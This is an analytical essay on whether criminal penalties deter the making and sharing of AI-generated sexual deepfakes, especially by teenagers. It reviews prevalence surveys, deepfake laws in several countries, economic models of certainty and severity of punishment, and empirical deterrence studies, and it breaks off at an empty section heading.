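# Do criminal penalties deter deepfake sexual abuse? Certainty, severity and young offenders

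## Deepfake sexual abuse and the laws against it

Deepfake sexual abuse means making, sharing or threatening to share AI-made sexual images of a real person without that person's consent. A deepfake is a picture, video or recording that looks or sounds genuine but was produced or altered by software. Sexual deepfakes usually combine a person's real face with a fake naked body. Many legislatures have made this conduct a crime, some with prison terms of several years, and many of the suspects are teenagers. Whether those penalties prevent any offences depends on who offends, how often, and what exactly the law forbids.

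### From specialist skill to phone app

The first deepfake videos appeared on the forum site Reddit in 2017. In *As Deepfake Bans Take Effect, Child Offenders Remain a Stumbling Block*, the journalist Jasmine Mithani (2025) recounts that they were slow to make, took a lot of computing power and often targeted celebrities. Celebrities were easier targets because early face-swapping programs had to learn a particular face from hundreds of pictures or more, and few private people had that many online.

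A nudify app, a service that turns an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude image, removes both obstacles. The user uploads one photograph of a clothed person. The software marks off the area that the clothes cover, and an image-generating model fills it with a body that fits the pose, skin tone and light. Its developers have already trained the model on a vast number of other pictures, so the user needs no skill, powerful computer or collection of photographs. Mithani describes a 13-year-old boy in Wisconsin who took a picture of a classmate celebrating her bat mitzvah, made a fake nude from it and shared it on Snapchat.

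The tools are also easy to find. Thorn, a US non-profit that works against child sexual abuse, surveyed young people for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), and the few who admitted making such images said they had found the software through app stores, search engines and social media. A teenager can now make an image within minutes of having the idea. This matters because the threat of punishment can only deter someone who stops to think about it.

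### The schoolmate and the anonymous adult

Two quite different people commit this offence, and much of the public argument about deterrence blurs them together.

One kind of offender is a schoolmate who targets someone he or she knows, using a photograph from the victim's social media account. If the schoolmate shares the result, it usually goes to people who know them both. Education Week (2025) reported that, of the few people in Thorn's survey who had made such images, more than half had shared them with friends or people at school, while 27% had kept them private. Victims in these cases often suspect someone immediately. Common Sense Media (2026), a US group that studies children's use of media, cites a Louisiana middle school that expelled a girl for starting a fight with a boy she had accused of making nude images of her and her friends.

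The other is an adult who posts under a pseudonym in a forum or chat group where members trade such images. He may never have met the woman in the picture, or he may be her colleague or former partner. She may not learn for months that the image exists. Police have caught some of these men, but investigators have to start from a username.

Punishment of a schoolmate depends on whether anyone reports him and what the school, parents and police do next, while for an anonymous adult the main uncertainty is whether anyone can identify him. If the schoolmate goes to court, it is usually a juvenile court, whereas the adult faces the full adult sentence. Evidence that a measure deters one of them is therefore weak evidence about the other. Some cases are mixed, such as a 16-year-old who posts to an anonymous group about a girl in his class.

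Nobody has a good count of how many deepfake sexual abuse offences are committed by children and how many by adults. The nearest figures cover the wider category of child sexual exploitation and abuse through digital technology. *Through Children's Eyes* (2026), from UNICEF's research office, Innocenti, found in surveys across 21 countries that the child already knew the perpetrator in 57% of cases. In the nine countries where the researchers could separate child from adult perpetrators, other children were responsible for more than one case in four and adults for about one in three.

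### How many pupils are victims, and how many are makers

People use "prevalence" to mean the share of pupils who have heard of a case, the share who have been victims or the share who have made an image. The first figure is by far the largest, and newspapers quote it most.

Evidence on sexual deepfakes in US schools comes mainly from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a think tank in Washington. Its report *Hand in Hand*, published in October 2025, found that 12% of 1,030 pupils in grades 9 to 12 had heard of a sexual deepfake that depicted someone associated with their school and was shared during the 2024–25 school year. The year before, the figure was 15% among 1,316 students asked about images that faked a person "in a sexually explicit or intimate manner" (Center for Democracy & Technology, 2024). A drop of three points between samples of this size is close to what chance alone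 could produce. The share also fell among teachers, from 11% to 8%, but rose among parents, from 7% to 10%, probably because parents were catching up with the news.

None of these figures is a victim rate, since a thousand pupils can hear about one image. Schools Week's *Quarter of teachers report pupils use AI to generate sexual images* covers a British survey in which almost one in four secondary teachers said that a pupil at their school had made an AI sexual image of a classmate. That suggests the problem has reached a lot of schools, but the survey doesn't measure how many pupils in each are involved either.

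For victims and makers the most recent US source is Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026), which put two direct questions to 657 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in November and December 2025:

- Had anyone, as far as they knew, "ever used technology to create deepfake nudes" of them? 4% said yes.
- Had they themselves "ever used technology to create deepfake nudes of someone else"? 2% said yes.

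In Thorn's previous survey, 6% of teenagers said they were victims and, again, 2% of young people said they had made such images. All these figures are uncertain. Two per cent of 657 is about 13 people, so a few careless or joking answers would change the result considerably. More girls than boys admitted making images (3% against 1%) and more boys than girls reported being victims (5% against 2%), which is the reverse of what pupils told the Center for Democracy & Technology about whom the images depict. I would not draw conclusions from these differences between girls and boys because there were so few cases.

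The totals may also be too low. Thorn recruited the teenagers through their parents, from a panel of people who had signed up to take surveys, and asked them to admit to something that may be a serious crime. Victims can only report images they know about. Still, 2% is usable as a rough estimate. At that rate, a school with 1,000 teenagers would have about 20 who have made such an image, and most of them will never go to court for it.

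The best evidence from outside the United States comes from UNICEF. In 2024 and 2025, interviewers visited nationally representative samples of about 1,000 internet-using children aged 12 to 17 in nine countries (Armenia, Brazil, Colombia, the Dominican Republic, Mexico, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Pakistan and Serbia). They asked how often in the past year "someone used Artificial Intelligence to create fake sexual images or videos of me", and counted every answer except "never" as a yes. UNICEF Innocenti estimated from the replies that over 1.1 million children had been victims in a single year. An earlier UNICEF statement, *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026), reported at least 1.2 million victims across 11 countries and a rate of 1 in 25 children in some of them. Both totals come from the same research project but cover different sets of countries, so the lower number does not indicate a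 decline.

Far more people fear deepfake sexual abuse than experience it. In a Common Sense Media survey of more than 1,300 US teenagers, 67% were afraid of becoming the victim of a deepfake, and some had begun posting fewer pictures of themselves, according to CSBA's *New survey highlights teen struggles with AI-generated sexually explicit material*.

### What the laws forbid

Laws differ in which acts they punish. A person can make an image, share it, threaten to share it, possess it, look at it, or supply the tool that made it, and few statutes cover all six.

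The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) is a narrow example. According to the Congressional Research Service, it creates crimes of publishing intimate images and places duties on online platforms, which the Federal Trade Commission enforces. One of the crimes is to "knowingly publish" a "digital forgery" of an identifiable person through an online service. Someone who makes an image and shows it to nobody commits no offence under the Act. The forgery must also be good enough that a reasonable person could not tell it from a genuine image. If the person depicted is an adult, prosecutors must also show that she did not consent, that she had not voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting, that the image is not a matter of public concern, and that the publisher either intended or caused harm. If the person is under 18, they must show an intent to abuse, humiliate, harass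 or degrade the minor, or to arouse or gratify someone's sexual desire.

Sexual deepfakes of minors can also fall under the much harsher laws against child sexual abuse material (CSAM). CSAM means sexual images of a person under 18, and many statutes define it to include AI-made images of real children. The U.S. Congress excluded from the new offence anything that already counts as "child pornography", the older legal term, leaving the worst images to the harsher statute. Federal child pornography law requires "sexually explicit conduct", which includes a lascivious display of the genitals but not all nudity. The makers of two fake nudes of the same 15-year-old could therefore face very different sentences.

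| Law | Act punished | Longest prison term | In force since |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal: TAKE IT DOWN Act (U.S. Congress) | Publishing online | 2 years (adult depicted), 3 years (minor) | 19 May 2025 |
| Same | Threatening to publish a deepfake | 18 months (adult), 30 months (minor) | 19 May 2025 |
| US federal CSAM statute, 18 U.S.C. § 2252A | Distributing | 20 years, minimum 5 | 1996, later amended |
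| Same | Making an altered image of a real minor in order to distribute it | 15 years | 2008 |
| Same | Possessing, or accessing in order to view | 10 years (20 if the child is under 12) | 1996, later amended |
| Louisiana, Revised Statutes 14:73.13 | Making or possessing a sexual deepfake of a minor | 20 years, minimum 5 | August 2023 |
| England and Wales, Sexual Offences Act 2003, s. 66B | Sharing, or threatening to share | 2 years for threats, or for sharing to cause distress or for sexual gratification; otherwise 6 months | 31 January 2024 |
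| Same Act, s. 66E | Making an image of an adult | 6 months | 6 February 2026 |
| England and Wales, Protection of Children Act 1978 and Criminal Justice Act 1988 | Making or sharing an image of a child; possessing one | 10 years; 5 years | 1995 for computer-made images |
| Australia, Criminal Code, s. 474.17A and 474.17AA | Sharing an image of an adult | 6 years, or 7 if the sender also made it | September 2024 |
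| South Korea, Act on Special Cases Concerning the Punishment of Sexual Crimes, art. 14-2 | Making or sharing | 7 years | 16 October 2024 |
| Same | Possessing, buying, storing or viewing | 3 years | 16 October 2024 |

The section numbers let readers check the current term, since legislatures often amend these provisions. None of the offences in the table covers supplying tools for making deepfakes, but some governments have begun to ban that separately.

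South Korea's law is the broadest, because someone who only views a sexual deepfake of an adult can go to prison for three years. Australia's federal offence carries a long sentence but, like the American one, applies only when someone sends the image. The small Thorn sample suggests that roughly a quarter of young people who make these images keep them to themselves. If so, laws that apply only to sending don't cover that group unless a CSAM statute applies.

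State laws in the US vary even more than the table shows. According to Mithani, every state had a law against sharing genuine intimate images without consent by June 2025, but many of those laws did not cover AI-made images. By March 2025 the advocacy group Public Citizen had counted 136 bills to close this gap in 39 states, Education Week reported. Louisiana's five-year minimum applies to offenders of any age, while Florida treats a first offence of using intimate images to harass someone as a misdemeanour. A few states have separate provisions for minors.

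The terms in the table are maximums, except for the two five-year minimums. A judge may impose a fine without prison time under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Most juvenile cases in the US go to state courts, where prosecutors have wide discretion over whether to charge.

### The vocabulary of deterrence

Criminologists distinguish three properties of a threatened punishment. **Certainty** is the probability that an offence leads to a consequence; the narrower term, certainty of apprehension, is the probability of being caught. **Severity** is how heavy the legal punishment is for someone who is convicted. **Celerity** is how quickly the consequence follows the offence. A school can suspend a pupil the next morning, while a trial may come a year later.

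They also distinguish two ways punishment might prevent crime. **General deterrence** works on people at large, as when a boy doesn't use a nudify app because he has heard that the police charged someone for using one. **Specific deterrence** works on the person punished, who doesn't offend again because of that punishment.

Severity is the only one of the three properties that a legislature can change just by editing a number in a statute. No statute in the table sets the certainty of a penalty, which depends on whether victims report the abuse, police investigate and companies keep usable records.

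### What a criminal law does besides deter

A law that deterred nobody could still be worth having. It publicly condemns conduct that some people still dismiss because the picture is not real. UNICEF calls on governments to criminalise the making, procuring, possession and distribution of AI-made CSAM partly on this ground, saying "there is nothing fake about the harm it causes". A criminal law also recognises the person depicted as the victim of a wrong and can entitle her to restitution. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a court that convicts must order the offender to pay it and to forfeit the material. Finally, without an offence to investigate, police generally have no basis for a warrant to search a phone or to demand an app company's customer records.

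These purposes support making the conduct an offence much more strongly than they support a long sentence. A conviction with a light penalty still condemns the conduct, recognises the victim and permits the search, although in some countries the more intrusive police powers are available only for offences with a maximum sentence above a set length. Someone who wants to raise a maximum from two years to seven has to argue either that offenders deserve the longer term or that it will prevent offences the shorter one would not.

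## How a threatened penalty is supposed to prevent an offence

An argument that longer sentences will prevent offences depends on an explanation of how threats change what people do. The usual explanation comes from economics, but the Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria set out its core in 1764. In *Of Crimes and Punishments*, he wrote that a punishment is effective if its harm to the offender exceeds what he expects to gain from the crime, allowing for how certain the punishment is. He called any severity beyond that superfluous "and therefore tyrannical". He also thought that a small, certain punishment makes a stronger impression than a harsh one that people hope to escape.

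Two centuries later the American economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, built a model on this comparison. In his model, a person commits an offence if he expects more utility (satisfaction of any kind) from it than from anything else he could do with his time. Offenders can have ordinary motives and differ from other people only in what they stand to gain and lose. Becker did not assume that they know everything or calculate quickly.

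### Benefit against expected cost

In the simplest model of deterrence, a person commits an offence if its benefit to him, b, is larger than the expected penalty, p × s, where p is his chance of being caught and s is how bad the sentence would be for him.

Entorf (2012), in *Certainty and Severity of Sanctions in Classical and Behavioral Models of Deterrence*, gives the example of a driver who can pay 3 euros for a parking space or risk a 20-euro fine. If inspectors catch one in ten drivers who don't pay, the expected fine is 2 euros, so a driver who cares only about the money doesn't pay. He saves the 3 euros even if he is fined, just as a boy who shows his friends a fake nude of a classmate has had his laugh before any teacher hears about it.

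A threatened penalty can change only some people's decisions. Many pupils would never make a sexual deepfake even if it were legal, and a few would make one whatever the penalty. Deterrence works on the people in between, for whom the benefit is close enough to the expected punishment that a change in its likelihood or severity changes their decision.

In this simple version, p and s matter equally. *On the Disutility and Discounting of Imprisonment and the Theory of Deterrence* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1999) works through a case with a 50% chance of a ten-year sentence, in which each year causes the offender 3 units of disutility. The expected disutility is 0.5 × 10 × 3 = 15. Raising the chance by a fifth, to 60%, increases it to 18, and so does raising the sentence by a fifth, to 12 years. The comparison has to use percentages because the unit of sentence length is arbitrary. One more unit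 could be an hour, which deters almost nobody, or a year, which might deter many.

If anything, the simple model supports severity rather than the certainty Beccaria preferred, because lengthening sentences costs less than catching more offenders. Polinsky and Shavell compare a 30% chance of four years in prison with a 24% chance of five. Both give an expected term of 1.2 years, so in the model they deter equally and fill the same number of prison places, but the second needs less police work. A government that considered only this would impose long sentences and catch few offenders.

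### What capture costs before any sentence

The simple model leaves out what happens to an offender before a court sentences him. His parents find out, the school suspends him, and friends may drop him. Criminologists use the term "informal sanctions" for penalties that parents, school or peers impose instead of a court. Nagin argues in *Deterrence* that arrest alone can trigger these sanctions, however light the eventual sentence, and that they may be far worse than the legal penalty. Some researchers call the resulting deterrent effect "fear of arrest".

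If c is this fixed cost, the expected cost of offending becomes p × (c + s). An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows a 1% change in another. The elasticity of the expected cost with respect to p is still 1, because p multiplies both c and s. With respect to s, it is only s/(c + s), because a longer sentence does not change c. If the shame and trouble of capture are three times as bad as the sentence, a 10% heavier sentence raises the expected cost by 2.5%, while a 10% higher chance of capture raises it by 10%.

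A small rise in the expected cost deters the people whose benefit was just above the old level, whether p or s went up. So if c and s are the same for everyone, the ratio for expected cost also holds for offences, and a one per cent heavier sentence prevents s/(c + s) times as many offences as a one per cent higher chance of capture.

Some of the harm of prison can be the same however long the sentence is. Polinsky and Shavell suppose that a prisoner suffers 200 units of harm in the first year, because the humiliation and stigma come early, and 10 in each later year. The expected harm from a 50% chance of a ten-year term is then 145 units. Lengthening the term by one fifth, to twelve years, raises it to 155, while increasing the chance by one fifth, to 60%, raises it to 174.

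Some evidence suggests that c is large for young people. Paternoster and Iovanni (1986), in *The Deterrent Effect of Perceived Severity*, cite an older survey that asked British youths about the most important consequence of arrest. Of those asked, 68% chose trouble with family or peers, 22% chose the risk of losing a job, and only 10% chose the punishment itself. These percentages don't measure the size of c or s, but they suggest that s is the smaller part of the total.

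After capture, a prosecutor still has to bring the case and a court has to convict. Entorf writes the overall chance of punishment as the product of the chances at each stage. He reports that in Germany the share of suspects whom courts formally convicted fell from 64% in 1981 to 42% in 2008, largely because prosecutors dropped more cases. If q is the chance that someone who has been caught receives the sentence, the expected cost is p × (c + q × s). Raising q has the same limited effect as raising s, because neither changes c. This fits Nagin's view, a refinement of Beccaria's rule, that the certainty of apprehension deters more than the severity of what follows.

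The fixed cost differs between offenders, though. An anonymous adult with a job and a family may have a great deal to lose from exposure, while a boy whose friends find the picture funny may lose little. The fixed cost may also shrink as p rises, because a criminal record may carry less shame where many people have one, as Durlauf and Nagin (2009) point out in *The Deterrent Effect of Imprisonment*. If so, the elasticity with respect to p is somewhat below 1.

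### Why four years is not twice two years

People usually care less about a penalty the further in the future it is. A yearly discount factor of 0.7 means that a year in prison counts for 70% as much if it starts a year later. At that rate, the first year of a sentence has a weight of 1, the second 0.7, the third 0.49 and the fourth about 0.34. A two-year term therefore has a total weight of 1.7 and a four-year term about 2.53, so doubling the sentence raises its weight by 49%.

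Each further year adds less to a sentence's present weight. Lengthening a two-year term to seven years multiplies the time served by 3.5 but raises the present weight by only 80%, to 3.06. Even an endless sentence would weigh no more than 3.33, which is less than twice the weight of a two-year term. Doubling the chance of capture, however, doubles the expected penalty.

A factor of 0.7 is low but plausible. In *Criminal Discount Factors and Deterrence*, Mastrobuoni (2016) estimated an average factor of 0.74 from differences in the sentences prisoners faced, created by a large collective pardon in Italy. At that value, a four-year sentence weighs 55% more than a two-year one. The estimate comes from people who had already been to prison, and it varied with age and education, so it may not hold for a first offender of 15. Polinsky and Shavell get a similar pattern with a much lower discount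 rate of 10% a year, at which a ten-year term weighs 62% more than a five-year one. *Crime, Punishment, and Myopia*, a study of young people arrested in Florida, says that longer sentences make crime substantially less attractive only if offenders' discount rates are relatively low.

Delay before the punishment starts matters in the same way. If the trial comes a year after the offence, a two-year term weighs 0.7 × 1.7 = 1.19 when the person decides whether to offend. Nagin notes that speed has a less clear effect on some people, because someone who dreads a punishment may prefer to get it over with.

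### Attitudes to risk, and present bias

Whether a longer sentence or a more likely one deters a person more depends partly on his attitude to risk. Polinsky and Shavell call a person risk averse about prison if he would rather serve ten years for certain than face even odds of eight or twelve. Each extra year is worse for him than the one before, so lengthening the sentence deters him more than raising its probability by the same proportion. If the harm of a sentence is the square of its length in years, a 50% chance of ten years has an expected harm of 50. Making the sentence one fifth longer raises that to 72, while making it one fifth more likely raises it only to 60. A risk preferrer would choose the gamble, and raising the probability deters him more.

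Judges and others with experience of the courts commonly held that certainty deters more than severity. In Becker's model, that could be true only if offenders prefer risk. But offenders who discount later years, or who dread the first year most, would rank sentences in the same way without any taste for risk. A taste for risk also explains very little if the only evidence for it is that certainty deters more. The fixed cost and the discount factor are better explanations because researchers can measure them separately.

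A steady discounter takes the same percentage off a cost for every year of delay, whereas a present-biased person sharply marks down anything that is not immediate, and further delay then matters less. If he halves every cost that comes later than today, his expected cost falls from p × (c + s) to half of that, and he offends more readily. But c and s shrink by the same proportion, so both elasticities are unchanged. Present bias by itself therefore weakens every delayed threat without favouring certainty over severity.

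It does favour certainty where capture has some immediate consequence. If a teacher takes a boy's phone and calls his parents the same afternoon, he feels part of c at once, while any sentence is months away. Entorf cites the legal scholar Richard McAdams, who concludes that a government can make either the consequences of a crime come sooner or its benefit come later.

### One decision in numbers

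Suppose a 15-year-old boy is thinking of making a fake nude of a classmate to amuse his friends. The benefit to him is 4 points (all numbers here are invented). If he is caught, the trouble with his parents, his school and other pupils counts for 60 points against him. The legal penalty, a possible two-year term weighted by the chance that a court would impose it, counts for 20.

| Situation | Expected cost at p = 1% | Expected cost at p = 10% |
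|---|---|---|
| No legal penalty (c = 60, s = 0) | 0.6 | 6.0 |
| Existing penalty (c = 60, s = 20) | 0.8 | 8.0 |
| Term twice as long, later years discounted at 0.7 (s = 29.8) | 0.9 | 9.0 |
| Penalty twice as heavy, no discounting (s = 40) | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| Existing penalty, chance of capture doubled | 1.6 | 16.0 |

At a 1% chance of capture, he makes the image in every row. Severity alone would stop him only if s exceeded 340 points, 17 times its present value. With the existing penalty, a chance of capture above 5% would stop him. At 10%, he doesn't make the image in any row, even the one with no legal penalty, because fear of his parents and school is enough to stop him.

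These results depend on the choice of c. With c at 20 and s at 60, the longer term would raise the expected cost by 37% instead of 12%. That is still well below the 100% increase from doubling p, but it is not trivial. An offender with little to fear from exposure would give more weight to the sentence.

The example also assumes that the boy knows the odds. Durlauf and Nagin replace p with the individual's estimate of it, so better policing deters only if it raises that estimate. The same must be true of s, since a longer sentence can't deter a boy who has never heard of it.

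### Rare and long, or frequent and short

Raising the certainty of punishment by a given percentage doesn't take the same resources as raising its severity by that percentage. A legislature can lengthen the maximum sentence with a vote alone, while doubling the share of offenders whom police catch may take investigators, forensic equipment and the cooperation of foreign companies. A government should therefore ask how much certainty to give up for a given increase in severity.

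Durlauf and Nagin compare certainty and severity by holding the expected sentence constant. A 10% chance of one year in prison and a 1% chance of ten years both come to 0.1 years per offence. If each extra year hurts more than the last, the rare long sentence deters better and needs less policing, which is why Becker concluded that low probabilities and long terms are best. Durlauf and Nagin doubt that premise, mainly because people discount the future. If each year counts 0.7 times as much as the one before, ten years weigh as much as 3.24 first years, so the expected penalty is 0.032 for the rare long sentence and 0.1 for the frequent short one. If being caught is also twice as bad in itself as the first year in prison, the figures become 0.052 and 0.3, and the rare long sentence has about a sixth of the deterrent weight.

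They also point out that more captures need not mean more prisoners. The prison population depends on the crime rate multiplied by p and by sentence length, so it falls if a 1% rise in p cuts crime by more than 1%, and grows if crime falls by less. From this analysis and their reading of the empirical studies, they tentatively conclude that shortening sentences and moving the money to the police could probably reduce crime in the United States without more spending. Durlauf and Nagin (2011) took up the proposal again in *Imprisonment and Crime*.

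The proposal to shorten long prison terms and spend the savings on detection applies less well to deepfake sexual abuse by teenagers. If few young offenders serve long terms, shortening them would save little. The argument for making punishment more certain still holds, but the money would have to come from somewhere else.

### Does severity need a minimum of certainty?

Some criminologists go further and argue that severity has no effect until certainty passes some threshold, because people do not take a less likely punishment seriously. Researchers call this the interaction or threshold hypothesis.

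Part of the idea is already in the model. Because p multiplies s, an extra 20 points of penalty adds 0.2 points to the boy's expected penalty when p is 1% and 2 points when p is 10%. But this effect grows smoothly with p, so there is no level at which severity suddenly begins to work. A threshold would require people to treat small chances as zero. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whom Entorf quotes, found that people either ignore highly unlikely events or give them too much weight, which would make even a remote threat count.

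The best-known evidence for the hypothesis comes from a survey of adults by the sociologists Harold Grasmick and George Bryjak, which Paternoster and Iovanni describe and criticise. Respondents said how big a problem the punishment for each of eight offences would be in their lives, and whether they had ever committed the offence. The correlation between expected severity and past offending was −0.37 among those who thought capture most likely, and −0.06, or practically nothing, among those who thought it least likely.

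Paternoster and Iovanni had three objections. Someone who says a punishment would be "a very big problem" may be thinking of his job and his family, so the question mixes c with s. The survey also compared present beliefs with past crimes. People who have offended and got away with it tend to conclude they have little to fear, which would produce the same correlation without deterrence. And the analysis left out other influences on crime, such as moral beliefs.

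They therefore ran a similar survey that measured perceptions before behaviour. In 1981 they asked tenth-grade pupils at nine high schools in a south-eastern US city how they saw the penalties for petty theft, vandalism, under-age drinking and marijuana use. A year later they asked what the pupils had done since. Expected severity had no deterrent effect on later behaviour, and informal penalties had the largest effects.

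This is good but not decisive evidence against the original finding, and the pupils were close in age to many of those who now make deepfakes. Beliefs can change in a year, and courts punish these offences lightly, so the study can't show how pupils would respond to a realistic threat of several years in custody. Severity has no effect when the chance of capture is zero, and the model gives good reason to think it has little effect when that chance is very small. The support for a specific threshold, such as 5% or 30%, is much weaker.

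### A new offence is not a higher penalty

Most research on severity is about the effect of making an existing penalty heavier. With deepfakes, many legislatures have instead criminalised conduct that was previously legal, which can have a very different effect.

Nagin illustrates the point with two curves that relate the crime rate to sentence length. Both show the same crime rate with no penalty and the same lower rate at the present penalty. Beyond that point, the first keeps falling steadily while the second flattens out. The present penalty therefore prevents the same amount of crime on both curves (absolute deterrence), but making it heavier prevents much more on the first (marginal deterrence). He thinks the evidence fits the second. For young offenders in Florida, for example, *The Deterrence Effect of Prison* puts the elasticity of crime with respect to sentence length no further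 from zero than −0.13.

For serious crimes like robbery, Nagin regards absolute deterrence as irrelevant to policy because nobody proposes to abolish the penalty. It is relevant for deepfakes because some places had no penalty until recently. Finding that longer sentences add little deterrence therefore does not show that creating the offence was pointless. With the 0.7 discount factor, the first two years of a possible sentence have a weight of 1.7, and the next two add only 0.83.

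A new offence can raise p as well as s, because it gives police a reason to investigate. It can also raise c, because parents or schools may react more strongly to a crime than to a cruel joke. If the boy's chance of capture rose from 1% to 2% when the law came into force, his expected cost would rise from 0.6 to 1.6, mostly because of the higher p. If nobody enforced the law and his chance of capture stayed at 1%, his expected cost would rise by only 0.2.

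However, some sexual deepfakes were already illegal before deepfake laws were passed. In England and Wales, the new offence of making a sexual deepfake covers only images of adults, because making one of a child was already a crime. A 15-year-old who targeted a classmate of the same age therefore already faced a legal threat. In such cases, a new statute may still make the rule clearer or better known, but its effect on the legal penalty is closer to an increase than to a first prohibition.

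A very heavy penalty may even make punishment less certain. Beccaria warned that overly cruel laws lead to impunity because people stop enforcing them. A victim's parents might hesitate to report a 15-year-old who could face a five-year minimum, and a prosecutor might drop the case. The higher s would then lower p or q, and the expected penalty could fall.

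## What happened to crime when certainty and severity changed

The model predicts that raising the chance of capture prevents more offences than lengthening the sentence by the same percentage, as long as being caught harms the offender in some way apart from the sentence. Testing this on real crime is hard because governments don't change policing or penalties at random. Cities hire more police when crime is rising, and legislatures lengthen sentences after a year of frightening crime, so the places with the toughest enforcement may well have the most crime.

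Early studies didn't solve this problem. In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers compared US states, measuring certainty by prison admissions per reported crime and severity by the median time served. Nagin explains that such comparisons couldn't separate the effect of penalties on crime from the effect of crime on penalties. They also couldn't separate deterrence from incapacitation (preventing crime by keeping offenders locked up). In the 1990s, researchers began to follow states over time, but they related crime to the number of prisoners per head. That number depends on how many offenders a state imprisons and how long it holds them, so these studies couldn't show which of the two matters more.

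More convincing studies use events that changed the risk of capture or the length of sentences for reasons unrelated to crime.

### More police on the street

In September 1944, German soldiers occupying Denmark arrested the country's entire police force. Crime rose immediately. According to an account that Nagin cites, robbery and other street crimes rose sharply, while fraud rose less.

Between March 2002 and July 2003, the US government raised its terror alert level four times, and anecdotal reports suggest that police presence around the National Mall in Washington increased by half each time. The economists Jonathan Klick and Alexander Tabarrok found significantly less crime in the city during the alerts. Since each alert soon ended, extra arrests and imprisonment can't explain much of the fall. Police in Cincinnati cut back on arrests for minor offences after a riot in 2001, and crime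 rose substantially.

The main source for the size of the effect over a longer period is *Are U.S. Cities Underpoliced?* (Chalfin and McCrary, 2015), a study of medium and large US cities from 1960 to 2010. Chalfin and McCrary argue that official counts of police officers contain large random errors from year to year, which make the effect of police look smaller than it is. After correcting for these errors, they estimated in an earlier version of the paper that 10% more police reduces crime by about 5%, weighting each crime by its cost to society. Violent crime fell more than property crime.

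McCrary (2018) stresses in a memo on the research that this is a short-run effect. He also asks how much of it is deterrence and how much is incapacitation, because extra officers frighten some offenders and lock up others.

The effect of police on crime depends on where they patrol as well as how many there are. In Minneapolis, 3% of addresses and intersections produced half of all calls to the police. The criminologists Lawrence Sherman and David Weisburd chose some of these "hot spots" at random and roughly doubled the patrols there. Total crime calls fell by 6% to 13% compared with the other hot spots. Nagin also describes a review of nine such evaluations, seven of which found significant reductions in crime. None found that much crime had moved to the surrounding streets, and in some cases crime fell there too.

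Nagin distinguishes two roles that police play. As "sentinels", they prevent crimes by being visible, and as "apprehension agents", they catch people who have already offended. He thinks most of the deterrent effect of policing comes from the sentinel role, and he finds little evidence that the apprehension role deters crime. For instance, faster responses to emergency calls don't lead to more arrests, because most people call long after the offender has left.

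### Tracing offenders with DNA

An investigation into a sexual deepfake starts after the image exists, so the most relevant evidence is on what happens to crime when police get better at tracing people. The best study of this, Anker, Doleac and Landersø's *The effects of DNA databases on the deterrence and detection of offenders*, suggests that better tracing can deter a great deal of crime.

Until 2005, Denmark's DNA database held profiles only of suspects in very serious crimes. In May of that year, a reform let police add anyone charged with an offence that carried a maximum sentence of at least 18 months. The share of charged men whose DNA police recorded rose from 4% in May to almost 40% in October. Men charged just before and just after the reform were otherwise much alike, so differences in their later behaviour are probably due to the database. The sample contained 38,674 men aged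 18 to 30.

Registration reduced a man's probability of a new conviction within a year by 6.5 percentage points, or 42%. These figures slightly understate the deterrent effect, because a registered man who reoffends is more likely to be convicted.

To separate the two effects, the economists used the time it took to analyse DNA. A crime-scene sample usually took up to four weeks, so if police charged a man within three weeks of the crime, a database match can't have led them to him. Any fall in these quick charges must come from a change in behaviour. From this, they estimated that registration prevented 0.52 crimes per man over three years, a fall of 32% from the pre-reform average of 1.63. The chance that police would solve a given crime rose from about 40% to 45%, or by roughly 12%. Dividing the 32% fall in crime by the 12% rise in that chance gives an elasticity of about −2.7.

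This fits Durlauf and Nagin's point that catching more offenders need not mean punishing more. Convictions per man fell by a fifth over three years, even though police solved a larger share of crimes. The share of charges that ended in conviction did not jump at the reform, so the deterrent seems to have been a higher chance of being identified.

I would treat −2.7 as a sign of a large effect more than as a precise number. It depends on assumptions, such as that the men responded equally for crimes that police solve quickly and crimes they solve slowly, although Anker and colleagues calculate that a 20% difference would only move it to −2.4 or −2.9. The men also knew that the police had their DNA, because they had given the sample. They may have overestimated what the police could do with it, perhaps from watching crime shows. If so, they were responding to a bigger change in risk than the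 real one.

The study found almost no effect on sexual offences. This is only weak evidence that sexual offenders don't respond, because these crimes made up less than 1% of reoffending and only a very large change would have been detectable in the sample. A database also adds little when the victim can already name the attacker.

Jennifer Doleac, one of the three economists, had earlier studied DNA databases in the United States by comparing how states treated people recently in prison for felonies. In an article for Brookings, she argues that expanding the databases to include people arrested for felonies and people convicted of lesser crimes would make the public much safer with little loss of privacy.

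### Very long sentences

California's "three strikes" law is the best-known test of severity. A person with two convictions for serious or violent felonies could face 25 years or more in prison for a third. People with two strikes have worse records than people with one, so simply comparing the two groups would be misleading.

Helland and Tabarrok (2007), in *Does Three Strikes Deter?*, made a better comparison, between people with two strikes and people with one strike who had stood trial for a second but were convicted of a lesser offence that didn't count. The groups were similar in age, race and time in prison, and differed mainly in how their trials had ended. Nagin reports that arrest rates were about 20% lower among those with two strikes, who faced a harsher sentence if convicted again.

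The law did deter crime, but it took the threat of very long sentences. If a third conviction would otherwise have meant five years in prison and the law raised this to 25, a 20% fall in crime implies an elasticity of crime with respect to sentence length of about −0.14. Helland and Tabarrok concluded that the cost of imprisoning people for so long probably far exceeded the value of the crimes prevented.

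During the 1990s, 25 states and the US Congress passed such laws. Kovandzic, Sloan and Vieraitis, in *"Striking Out" as Crime Reduction Policy*, found no significant reduction in crime rates from these laws in 188 cities. The two results are compatible because few people have two strikes, so even a 20% fall in their offending would hardly show up in a whole city's crime rate.

Under Project Exile in Richmond, Virginia, federal prosecutors took over gun cases against people with felony records, who then faced much longer terms than under state law. Steven Raphael and Jens Ludwig compared adult and juvenile arrests for homicide, and compared Richmond's gun homicides with those in cities where gun homicides had followed a similar trend. According to Nagin, they found no apparent deterrent effect, and neither did two studies of young people moving into the adult courts.

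One study of long sentences was more encouraging. The economists Daniel Kessler and Steven Levitt examined an earlier Californian law that, among other things, added five years to the sentences of people convicted of serious felonies. Those people would have spent the first few years in prison anyway, so incapacitation can't explain a quick fall in crime. Kessler and Levitt found that some crime rates fell by 4%.

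### The Italian pardon

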